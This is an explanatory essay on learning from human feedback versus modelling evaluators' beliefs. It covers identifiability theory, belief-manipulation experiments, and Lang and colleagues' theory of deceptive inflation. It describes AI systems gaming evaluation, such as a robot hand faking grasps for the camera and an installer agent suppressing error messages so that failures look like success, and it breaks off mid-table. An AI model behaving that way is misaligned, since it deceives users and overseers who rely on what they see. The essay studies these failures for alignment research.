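# Learning from human feedback versus modelling human beliefs in AI alignment

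## What is the difference between learning from feedback and modelling beliefs?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people have. Most of those goals are hard to write down as a formula, so developers let a system learn them from people's judgements of its behaviour. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a model of what human evaluators prefer, then train a system to score highly on that model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit the method with a decisive role in steering large language models toward human objectives. An evaluator's judgement depends on both what they want and what they believe, but standard RLHF treats it as direct evidence of what they want. A smaller line of research adds a human belief model, an explicit account of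 what the evaluator believes, and uses it to interpret the feedback. When the evaluator is mistaken, the two approaches can infer different goals from the same feedback.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by watching video clips and picking the better ones. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators rewarded this because they could not judge depth from that angle. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

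Taken at face value, the evaluators' approval meant that the behaviour in the clip was good, and a learner that reads it this way will hover in front of the object more often. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest another reading, that the evaluator values grasping and thinks a grasp took place. The credit then goes to grasping, which never happened in the clip, and the learner should start grasping. This reading also requires someone to know or estimate what the evaluator believed.

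### Learning from comparisons

A system in training acts step by step in an environment, and the sequence of states and actions in one episode is called a trajectory. Each step has a reward, a number that measures how good the step is by the person's own goals. The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and training searches for a policy with a high average return. In RLHF nobody supplies the rewards, so the learner has to infer them.

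*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of learning from feedback that later work usually cites as its starting point. Three processes run side by side. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible. In the second, a person compares pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third trains a neural network, the reward predictor, to fit all the comparisons so far. The program chooses the pairs of clips on which several copies of the predictor disagree most.

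People have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. People could not readily demonstrate the behaviour for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. The method also needed little human feedback. With 700 human comparisons per task, it nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 judgements, made in less than an hour. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing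 a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip.

Two details of these experiments concern what evaluators can know. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. In the game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because the short clips confused the evaluators.

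### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

To turn choices into numbers, a learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard assumption is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference between the options is larger. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) write it as follows in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

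P(first preferred) = sigmoid(β × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories. The function sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. If the first return exceeds the second by 2 and β is 1, the person prefers the first trajectory with a probability of about 0.88. If the returns are equal or β is 0, the probability is 0.5. Elo ratings in chess use a similar formula to predict the chance of a win from a gap in points. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model for real evaluators by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy. This lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps the probability at 0.95.

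Suppose an evaluator sees everything, follows the formula exactly and answers unlimited comparisons. The learner can then measure how often each trajectory beats every other. Each frequency corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, because the sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs. If trajectory B beats A in 88% of comparisons and β is 1, B's return is 2 higher. If C beats A in 27%, C's return is 1 lower. The returns of A, B and C might be 0, 2 and −1, or 100, 102 and 99; both sets predict the same choices. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues take this result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). The constant does not affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's average return equally. The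 comparisons do not always determine the reward of each step, because different step rewards can add up to the same total, but the choice of policy depends only on the totals.

This is a strong result for the belief-free approach, but it holds for an idealised person. Skalse and colleagues stress that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. An evaluator who never errs reveals less, because they always prefer B to A whether B is slightly or vastly better. The learner can then infer the order of the trajectories but not how much better one is than another. These differences matter when outcomes are uncertain. For example, returns of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as returns of 0, 9 and 10, but an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes, worth 5 on average, is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second.

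The theorem also requires an evaluator who responds to what actually happened. The people watching the robot hand were mistaken about what had happened and judged it accordingly, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced their error.

### Inferring desires and beliefs together

Cognitive scientists came to the problem from a different side. They wanted to explain how people work out what others want and think by watching what they do. One influential answer is inverse planning, which Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, trace to work including Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Planning starts from a goal and produces actions that serve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goal would have produced them. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

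P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

A goal is more credible if someone with that goal would probably have acted as the person did, and if the goal was plausible to begin with. In machine learning, inferring a person's goals from their actions is called inverse reinforcement learning.

An observer who infers only goals will misread anybody who acts on a false belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who crosses the campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. Presumably he wants a book and thinks the library is open. But he might be almost sure it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the drop box. Several pairs of desire and belief can therefore explain the same walk. Bayesian theory of mind extends inverse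 planning to infer desires and beliefs together, weighing each pair by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the action.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with animations of a hungry student and three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, of which at most two are on campus. The student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats Korean. Most observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

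The model reaches this conclusion by testing combinations of desires and starting beliefs. For each one, it calculates what the student can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs, and how likely he then is to take the step he took, given that walking takes effort. The last calculation assumes the same noisily rational choice as RLHF, except that the student picks what looks best by his own beliefs. A liking for Mexican food and a false belief about the far parking spot together explain the whole walk. An observer who assumes that the student knew where every truck was can only explain the detour as a slip.

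Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates of the student's desires correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings of 16 participants, and its estimates of his beliefs at 0.78. For a reduced version, in which the student always knows the true state of the world, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Leaving out false beliefs therefore also made the inferences about desires worse, which is the result that matters for alignment. A crude rule based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). All these figures measure agreement with human observers. The student is a cartoon character with no real beliefs, so the study cannot show whether the observers would have been right about a real person.

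### What each approach is for

The belief-free approach can teach a system tasks that people can recognise but can neither demonstrate nor define. Christiano and colleagues also wanted it to work with non-expert evaluators, scale to large problems and take little of anyone's time. With a belief model, developers would have another component to specify, and they could get it wrong. When evaluators make mistakes, a developer can improve what the evaluators see without changing the inference, as OpenAI did with the white lines.

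That remedy works only if somebody notices the mistake and knows how to correct it. Belief modelling is for cases where evaluators cannot reliably check the behaviour even with help. Lang and Forré place it within scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that exceed human abilities. They hope that a learner can still infer the right goal from flawed feedback if it treats the feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave practical testing to future work.

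### What an evaluator can be wrong about

The robot hand illustrates a false belief about what the system did. Such beliefs often arise because the evaluator sees too little. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and hides the error messages, so a user who sees no errors may conclude that the installation went well. But full access does not always help. Lang and Forré point out that a person can read every line of an attempted proof and still not be skilled enough to tell whether it is correct.

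A person who sees everything can still misunderstand the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. An evaluator prefers a clip of the robot moving toward the left edge because they think the grid wraps around and the robot will reappear on the right, beside the treasure. If the grid does not wrap around, the robot is heading for a dead end. A learning algorithm that uses the true layout and treats the evaluator as knowing it too may infer that the person simply likes the left edge. Researchers have built algorithms that estimate such misunderstandings along with the person's goals.

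An evaluator who understands the situation can still be wrong about what the system is capable of. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The evaluator understands the road and has interpreted the clip correctly, but prefers the short road because they believe the trained car will drive perfectly. If training produces a less skilful driver, that preference can lead it to drive off the cliff. If the evaluator has too little confidence in the car, a capable car would take the longer road unnecessarily.

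Finally, evaluators hold beliefs about what will happen after a clip ends. Someone who compares two fragments of a chess game and cares only about winning may choose the one in which the opponent loses a queen. This person values the capture only as a step toward victory, and in some positions it may be a blunder. Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up the rewards inside each clip, which, as Marklund and Van Roy observe, amounts to assuming that expectations about the rest of the game don't influence the choice.

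The four kinds of error overlap. The evaluator of the treasure grid misjudges what will happen because of an error about the dynamics, and the evaluator of the car does so because of an error about its skill. Correcting each kind still requires different information. A better camera would have corrected the error about the robot hand, but it would not help someone who has seen the whole drive and overrates the driver.

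### A scale from simple to detailed models of the person

RLHF does use a model of the person, namely the choice formula, in which only β can be adjusted. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) note that every method of learning from human feedback needs some account of how people give it, and that the usual accounts describe people as noisy but unbiased. The 10% of random answers is a small refinement to this model. Kaufmann and colleagues survey other refinements, such as a separate β for each evaluator or one that varies with the question.

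Lang and colleagues add beliefs to the same formula by replacing each return with the average return over all the trajectories the evaluator thinks possible, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator is certain of the truth, all the weight falls on the trajectory that occurred, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Standard RLHF is therefore a special case of belief modelling in which the evaluator is always right about what happened.

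Some made-up numbers for the robot hand show the difference. A real grasp has a return of 2, and hovering in front of the object or lying idle has a return of 0. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the hovering hand has grasped the object expects a return of 1.8 from that clip. With β at 1, the evaluator prefers it to a clip of the idle hand with a probability of about 0.86. A learner that uses the ordinary formula therefore values hovering at 1.8 more than lying idle. If a learner is instead given the 90% figure and the fact that hovering is worth no more than idling, it divides 1.8 by 0.9 and gets a return of 2 for a grasp.

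Changing β cannot account for a false belief, because a low β describes a person whose errors fall on both sides and average out over many comparisons, while a false belief pushes every judgement of the hovering hand in the same direction. But the learner in the example got its answer only because it was given the correct figure of 90%. If it had assumed 50%, it would have estimated the value of a grasp at 3.6. A more detailed model of the person has more such quantities, which somebody has to supply or estimate. Lindner and El-Assady, who want more realistic models, concede that researchers use simple ones mainly to keep learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make learning harder.

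## Do people's beliefs change the feedback they give?

Modelling evaluators' beliefs is worth the extra complexity only if those beliefs affect their feedback. The robot hand example suggests that they do, but it is a single anecdote, and the food-truck study tested how people interpret a cartoon character rather than how they give feedback. A proper test has to change what people believe, keep what they want the same, and check whether their feedback changes. Two research groups have tried this, one by changing beliefs about a task's dynamics and the other by changing beliefs about the system's skill.

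### Planning a path past cliffs

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial in which 211 people helped plan routes for a cartoon elf called Elfie. Each map was a 6-by-12 grid of tiles with 12 to 25 holes, and any tile next to a hole counted as a cliff edge. Everyone had the same goal of getting Elfie to a cookie without a fall, but they read different descriptions of the ground.

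The best route depends on the ground. Shaheen and colleagues calculated it by subtracting 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and adding 10 for the cookie. On slippery ground, Elfie had a one-in-three chance of sliding into the hole from a tile beside it. Each step along the edge therefore loses about 33 extra points on average, which justifies a long detour. On stable ground, a step along the edge loses only the usual 1 point, so the short route is best.

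The trial had two stages. In the first, participants saw pictures of dry grass and of ice and snow, and the experimenters randomly assigned each person to one of these settings. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge and on a route away from it. They also drew their own route. These responses recorded each person's beliefs and habits before the main manipulation.

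In the second stage, the experimenters again randomly assigned people to read one of two texts. Some read that the ground was stable and the cliff edges completely safe, while others read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Some participants therefore saw ice while reading that Elfie would not slip. Everyone rated the risk of the edge route again and then gave feedback.

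Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Seeing her slip or cross safely would have changed their beliefs during the experiment, so it would have been impossible to tell which belief each answer was based on.

People gave feedback in three ways, in random order, with five scored maps for each:

- In comparisons, they picked the better of two routes, one suited to stable ground and the other to slippery ground.
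- In corrections, they dragged points on a proposed route to change it.
- In off-switch interventions, they placed up to five obstacles in Elfie's way. Each obstacle cut the plan short, and the program worked out a new route from there.

For the corrections and interventions, three of the five proposed routes clashed with the pictures, so that people could not simply accept every route. Shaheen and colleagues put all the feedback on one scale, where a high score means cautious feedback. They measured how far each route that a participant chose or produced lay from the best routes for stable ground and from the best routes for slippery ground.

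### What the mediation analysis found

Comparing the two groups would show whether the text changed people's feedback, but not whether it did so by changing their beliefs. To test this, Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through some measured quantity and a part that does not. Here the treatment was the text and the measured quantity was the rated risk of slipping.

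The calculation first estimates how much the text changed the risk ratings. In the grass setting, people who read the safe text rated the risk 1.326 standard deviations lower than people who read the danger text. The calculation then estimates how much feedback varies with the risk rating among people who read the same text. In the grass setting, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with feedback 0.448 standard deviations more cautious. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the text's influence on feedback that passed through beliefs. The rest of the influence is the direct effect.

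| | Grass | Ice and snow |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on rated risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of rated risk on caution in feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of the safe text (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect of the safe text | −0.475 | −0.662 |

By lowering the perceived risk, the safe text moved feedback towards the bolder routes by about 0.6 standard deviations on grass and about 0.3 on ice. Neither interval for this indirect effect includes zero. The difference between the two settings (−0.267) may be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.641 to 0.102.

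The direct effects are also significant. If the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, beliefs account for a little over half of the text's influence on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the rest may also be due to beliefs, because a single five-point question is a crude measure of people's expectations, and the analysis counts anything the question missed as direct. But people may also have taken the texts as a hint about which routes the experimenters wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route, but the safe text opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which may still have suggested one.

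Such hints do affect evaluators. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the rewards of a driving game fixed and changed how they collected comparisons. People's choices shifted when they saw calculated scores for each clip or were trained to judge clips in a particular way, and in some cases when only the wording of the question changed. So feedback also depends on how people understand the task, which could partly explain the direct effect in the cliff trial.

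The indirect effect is harder to establish because people were randomly assigned a text, but not how high they rated the risk after reading it. A cautious person might both expect more slipping and prefer safer routes, without the expectation causing the preference. Shaheen and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for the ratings and routes from the first stage. The firmest finding is still that the same text changed both beliefs and feedback in people with the same stated goal, because random assignment supports it directly.

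The analysis found no evidence that the type of feedback affected either the link between beliefs and feedback or the direct effect. This gives developers no reason to expect that replacing comparisons with corrections would stop false beliefs from affecting feedback. With roughly a hundred people in each setting, though, the trial could have missed a modest difference between the types.

It is harder to say how far the result applies beyond the grid. About 97% of the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, most of them undergraduates, and their average age was 20. The two texts were blunt and contradicted each other completely, while real misconceptions are often subtler. Participants also saw no system in action, whereas in ordinary RLHF people usually judge clips of one and may discover that the ground is firmer than they thought. Shaheen and colleagues reply that a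 wary evaluator may stop the system before it tries the edge, and so never find out. They add that people often hold on to beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence. Both points are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

### Beliefs about the driver

Dandekar and colleagues, who gave the example of the car on the cliff road, also tested how beliefs about a system's skill affect people's preferences. One group of participants watched videos of a self-driving car behaving well, another watched videos of one crashing, and a third watched neither. The researchers compared the groups' preferences.

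The groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen safe driving differed from people who had seen crashes (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta for the second comparison was 0.31, which statisticians usually call a small effect. If one value is drawn at random from each group, Cliff's delta is the probability that the first is higher minus the probability that the second is. It is 0 if the groups overlap completely and 1 if every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. With no ties, 0.31 means that the value from the group with generally higher values is the higher of the two about 65% of the time.

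Neither group that watched videos differed significantly from the unprimed group. The experiment therefore can't show whether the good driving raised people's confidence in the car, the crashes lowered it, or both. It also doesn't show how accurately ordinary evaluators, who haven't watched such videos, understand the system they are training.

The filtering is a bigger concern. Exclusions cut the number of participants from 259 to 146 and then to 138, little more than half. Dandekar and colleagues also used only the answers that people gave with high confidence. They defend that choice, and it does remove guesses. But if a crash video makes people less sure of their answers, the filter will remove different kinds of answers from different groups, and the remaining groups will no longer be comparable in the way that random assignment made them. A developer who trains a system on all the comparisons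 should also expect a different effect, possibly a weaker one.

The evidence that the videos worked by changing beliefs is weaker than in the cliff trial. Dandekar and colleagues measured beliefs only by having the language model GPT-4 score participants' free-text responses. A crash video might lower someone's estimate of the car's skill, or it might just remind them of accidents and make them favour caution, whatever they think of the car.

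Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give a reason to take the second reading seriously. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people make up preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, or answer without having an opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions, so they do not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If a video changes a preference that the person has only just made up, there is no stable goal for a belief model to recover. The problem is worst for judgements about values and seems less likely for Elfie's route, where the goal is simple and the experimenters spelled it out.

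There is also some evidence that early impressions of a system fade. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Annotators who saw three errors at the start made slightly more unnecessary corrections afterwards, but this effect may have been spurious. General attitudes towards AI were a better predictor of how people performed. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer of its errors through. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey on attitudes, so this pattern comes from a self-selected group.

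### Watching a robot succeed or fail

In practice, evaluators form their beliefs about a system largely by watching it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, using a real robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Sixty people each supervised 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but its movements followed a fixed plan.

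Wang and colleagues found that people overlooked a smaller share of the competent robot's mistakes than of the incompetent robot's. They had expected people to trust the competent robot and so overlook more of its mistakes. People failed to correct about 3% of the failures the competent robot was about to make, compared with 11% for the incompetent robot. People also stepped in needlessly in about 10% of the attempts that the competent robot would have completed, compared with 2% for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

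The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not measure what people expected from attempt to attempt. The two groups also had different amounts of work, since the incompetent robot was heading for failure 48 times and the competent one 16 times. Fatigue could make supervisors miss more corrections, but people missed more in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against that explanation.

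This result shows how a belief model can go wrong. Suppose a designer assumes, as Wang and colleagues did at first, that people correct a trusted robot less. The model would then treat a missing correction as weaker evidence of approval when the robot is competent than when it is incompetent. In this experiment, people left far more of the incompetent robot's failures uncorrected, so the adjustment would have been in the wrong direction. The designer has to know how evaluators' beliefs affect their feedback as well as what those beliefs are, and intuition about that effect can be wrong.

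### Measuring beliefs directly

In the cliff trial, the experimenters changed a belief, asked about it directly, and then collected the kinds of feedback used to train AI systems. Some other recent studies also try to measure what evaluators or teachers believe, but none of them includes all three steps.

The newest study, *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), analysed 30 people who taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins by placing one card at a time. The learner commented on what it had worked out so far. One version also kept an estimate of what the teacher thought the learner knew. When that estimate seemed wrong, it told the teacher which alternatives it had not yet ruled out.

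Teachers of this version chose more informative cards and rated its comments as more useful. After each session, teachers also rated their confidence that they had understood what the learner knew. These ratings averaged 2.90 for the version that modelled the teacher and 2.45 and 2.66 for two simpler ones, but the differences were not significant. Many participants wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart.

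People's feedback can therefore improve without any clear change in the confidence they report. Their beliefs may still have changed, because a teacher can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one. To find out whether a belief is right, an experimenter has to ask what the teacher thinks the learner knows, rather than how sure the teacher feels, and compare the answer with the truth.

Researchers can also infer the belief from something else that people write. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle and write what they meant each lesson to teach. A language model measured the gap between these intentions and what the robot had learned. Giving the teachers feedback based on this gap improved their teaching more than feedback on the robot's performance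 did. But the gap does not necessarily come from a false belief about how the robot learns, since someone who understands the robot perfectly can still choose a bad example.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured participants' beliefs before the task. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Before AI help, both groups were right about 60% of the time. In one part of the study, a single AI adviser then argued for one answer to each claim, and its answers were correct only half the time. The mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, while the sceptics' rose from 59% to 64%.

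The same kind of advice was therefore associated with different changes in people with different outlooks. Rahman and colleagues could not assign those outlooks at random, so some other difference between the two groups may explain the contrast. They also did not train a system on the judgements. The starting scores matter more for belief modelling, because someone's general position on COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim right. A belief model that includes only an evaluator's broad views may therefore lack the specific belief needed to interpret a judgement.

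### From altered feedback to a worse system

The cliff trial is good evidence that feedback reflects both what people want and what they believe, and the car experiment is weaker evidence of the same. Neither measures how much worse a system performs when it learns from such feedback. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a system on their participants' answers. Dandekar and colleagues offer a mathematical bound and a simulation, but acknowledge that they did not test a full RLHF pipeline.

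The damage can't be inferred from the size of the shift in feedback. For example, a map might have a short route of 11 steps, four of them on tiles beside a hole, and a detour of 17. If the ground is stable but the evaluator thinks it is slippery, the evaluator prefers the detour. A learner that assumes the evaluator knows the ground is stable may conclude that the evaluator dislikes edges. The trained system then takes the detour, wasting six steps and losing 6 points.

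Suppose the ground is slippery but the evaluator thinks it is stable. The evaluator prefers the short route, and a learner that assumes they know about the ice may conclude that they hardly mind a fall. The trained system takes the route along the edge, where Elfie gets past all four tiles with a probability of (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2. She falls about four times out of five, for an average loss of about 80 points.

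In both cases the evaluator chose the wrong route from the same two options, but one mistake is more than ten times as harmful as the other. To measure how much harm false beliefs do in practice, researchers would have to train systems on feedback from misinformed people and score the results by what those people actually wanted.

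## What does a learner pick up when the evaluator cannot see everything?

Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what a system learns from feedback that is mistaken because the evaluator sees too little. In their model, the system sees the full state of its environment at every step, but the evaluator sees only an observation of it, such as a log file or a camera image. This is called partial observability. Two different states can produce the same observation, so the evaluator sometimes has to guess which one occurred.

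Lang and colleagues also make learning easier by assuming a single evaluator with fixed goals who answers unlimited comparisons and exactly follows the formula for noisily rational choice. They concede that real people don't choose like this, but they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

### From approval to the observation return

The evaluator compares trajectories by the returns they expect, given their beliefs about what happened. An ordinary RLHF learner mistakes these estimates for the true returns. With enough comparisons, it recovers the evaluator's estimate for every trajectory, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues call this estimate the observation return:

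G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

Here s is the trajectory that occurred, and O(s) is what the evaluator saw of it. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the evaluator then assigns to trajectory s′, and G is the true return. In the robot hand example, hovering has an observation return of 1.8 but a true return of 0.

Training then searches for the policy with the highest average observation return, J_obs, although the evaluator wants the policy with the highest average true return, J. The system therefore learns to do whatever looks best to the evaluator, even when another behaviour would be better.

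This derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator, although different states may look alike. With a noisy sensor, the same trajectory would look better at some times than at others, so each choice frequency would be an average of several probabilities. Because the sigmoid is curved, applying its inverse to that average would not give the evaluator's average estimate.

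### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory can look better or worse than it is. Its overestimation error is max(G_obs − G, 0), and its underestimation error is max(G − G_obs, 0). Hovering in front of the object has an overestimation error of 1.8 and an underestimation error of 0. A policy's overestimation error, E⁺, and underestimation error, E⁻, are the averages of these errors over the trajectories it produces.

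Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure. For both, they compare a policy with a reference policy, using the policy that best achieves the evaluator's real goals as the reference.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is also higher. The evaluator overestimates it more, and it gets a better score.
- A policy shows overjustification if its E⁻ is lower than the reference policy's and its J is also lower. The evaluator underestimates it less, but it achieves less of what they want.

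Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave household examples of deceptive inflation and overjustification to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play may sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. A child may also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the work. This is overjustification because the cleaning takes longer and the parents can't watch television in peace.

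The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. If the student instead describes the work in detail for the whole hour, the advisor learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

A policy can be deceptive in this sense even if the system does not intend to mislead anyone and has no model of what the evaluator believes. Emmons told Filan that the definition covers behaviour found by trial and error. If hiding a mistake happens to earn more approval, training reinforces it. The definition is therefore easier to apply than one based on intentions, but it also covers behaviour many people would hesitate to call deception.

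The reference policy keeps the definition of deception from covering too much. Emmons gave the example of an agent that stands still instead of reading page 79 of a phone book aloud. People end up knowing less about the page, but standing still is hardly deceptive. Comparing returns leaves out facts that nobody cares about, and using the best policy as the reference sets a standard based on doing the task well. Filan noted the odd result that a system can count as deceptive if it informs people less than a best policy that happens to keep them unusually well informed. Emmons said the researchers considered letting users choose the reference but decided that a poor choice could change the definition's meaning too much.

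It is also debatable how bad overjustification is. Filan suggested that someone designing the next system might welcome an agent that makes an effort to show what it is doing. Emmons agreed that there is a trade-off between getting information and completing the task, and described overjustification as a tax on caution. The definition counts the loss in task performance but not the later value of the information, unless the evaluator's return already includes it.

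### Why at least one failure must follow

Theorem 4.5 of the paper states that a policy trained in this way must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if observations are deterministic, the reference policy is truly best but does not look best, and the trained policy looks best but is not truly best.

The proof starts from a single trajectory. The difference between how good it looks and how good it is equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error, since one of the two is always zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives:

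J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose the best policy has a true average return of 10 but looks worth 8, while the trained policy has a true average return of 7 but looks worth 9. J_obs − J is then −2 for the best policy and +2 for the trained policy, so E⁺ − E⁻ is 4 higher for the trained policy. This means the trained policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. If its E⁺ is higher, the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, because it also looks better than the best policy. If its E⁻ is lower, it shows overjustification, because it is also worse than the best policy.

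*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. An inferior policy can look best only if the error in its favour grows by at least as much as its true return falls. In the example, the error grows by 4 and the true return falls by 3.

The conditions about which policy is best and which looks best also rule out ties. If the two policies looked equally good, the trained one would not have a higher J_obs, so a rise in E⁺ would not meet the definition of deceptive inflation. The theorem does not show that RLHF always fails under partial observability, since training can find the best policy if it also looks best. Nor does the theorem estimate how often the best policy differs from the best-looking one in practice, or how much return is lost when they differ.

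A trained policy can fail even when the evaluator underrates it. In a case based on one of Lang and colleagues' examples, with made-up numbers, a system can choose between four outcomes with returns of 3, −10, 2 and 1. The evaluator cannot tell the 3 from the −10, or the 2 from the 1, and considers all four equally likely, so either outcome in the first pair looks worth −3.5 and either in the second looks worth 1.5. If trying for the 1 carries a small risk of ending in the −10, training settles on the 2, which the evaluator underrates by 0.5. The evaluator would have underrated the best outcome, the 3, by 6.5. Compared with choosing the 3, both the underestimation error and the return are lower, which makes this overjustification, although the system has not demonstrated anything to the evaluator and has only avoided a good outcome that looks the same as a terrible one.

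### Hiding installation errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that sets up software on a user's computer. The agent installs graphics card drivers and then has three options for CUDA, a software platform that needs those drivers. It can skip CUDA, install it normally or install it while suppressing error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. A successful installation prints a confirmation whether or not the agent suppresses errors, and a normal failure prints an error. After a suppressed failure, the log contains only the confirmation for the drivers, as if the agent had skipped CUDA.

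The drivers add 1 to the return, and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors. With r = 1, the return is 1 for skipping CUDA, 11 for success, −4 for an open failure and −5 for a hidden failure.

An evaluator who sees a log with only the drivers in it has to judge whether a CUDA failure was hidden. The return is 1 if there was no hidden failure and −5 if there was. If the evaluator gives a hidden failure probability h, their estimate of the return is (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5), or 1 − 6h. At h = 0.5, the estimate is −2. The evaluator can tell the true return from any of the other logs.

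If CUDA installs successfully half of the time, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True average return | Looks worth at 10% suspicion | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | 0.4 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
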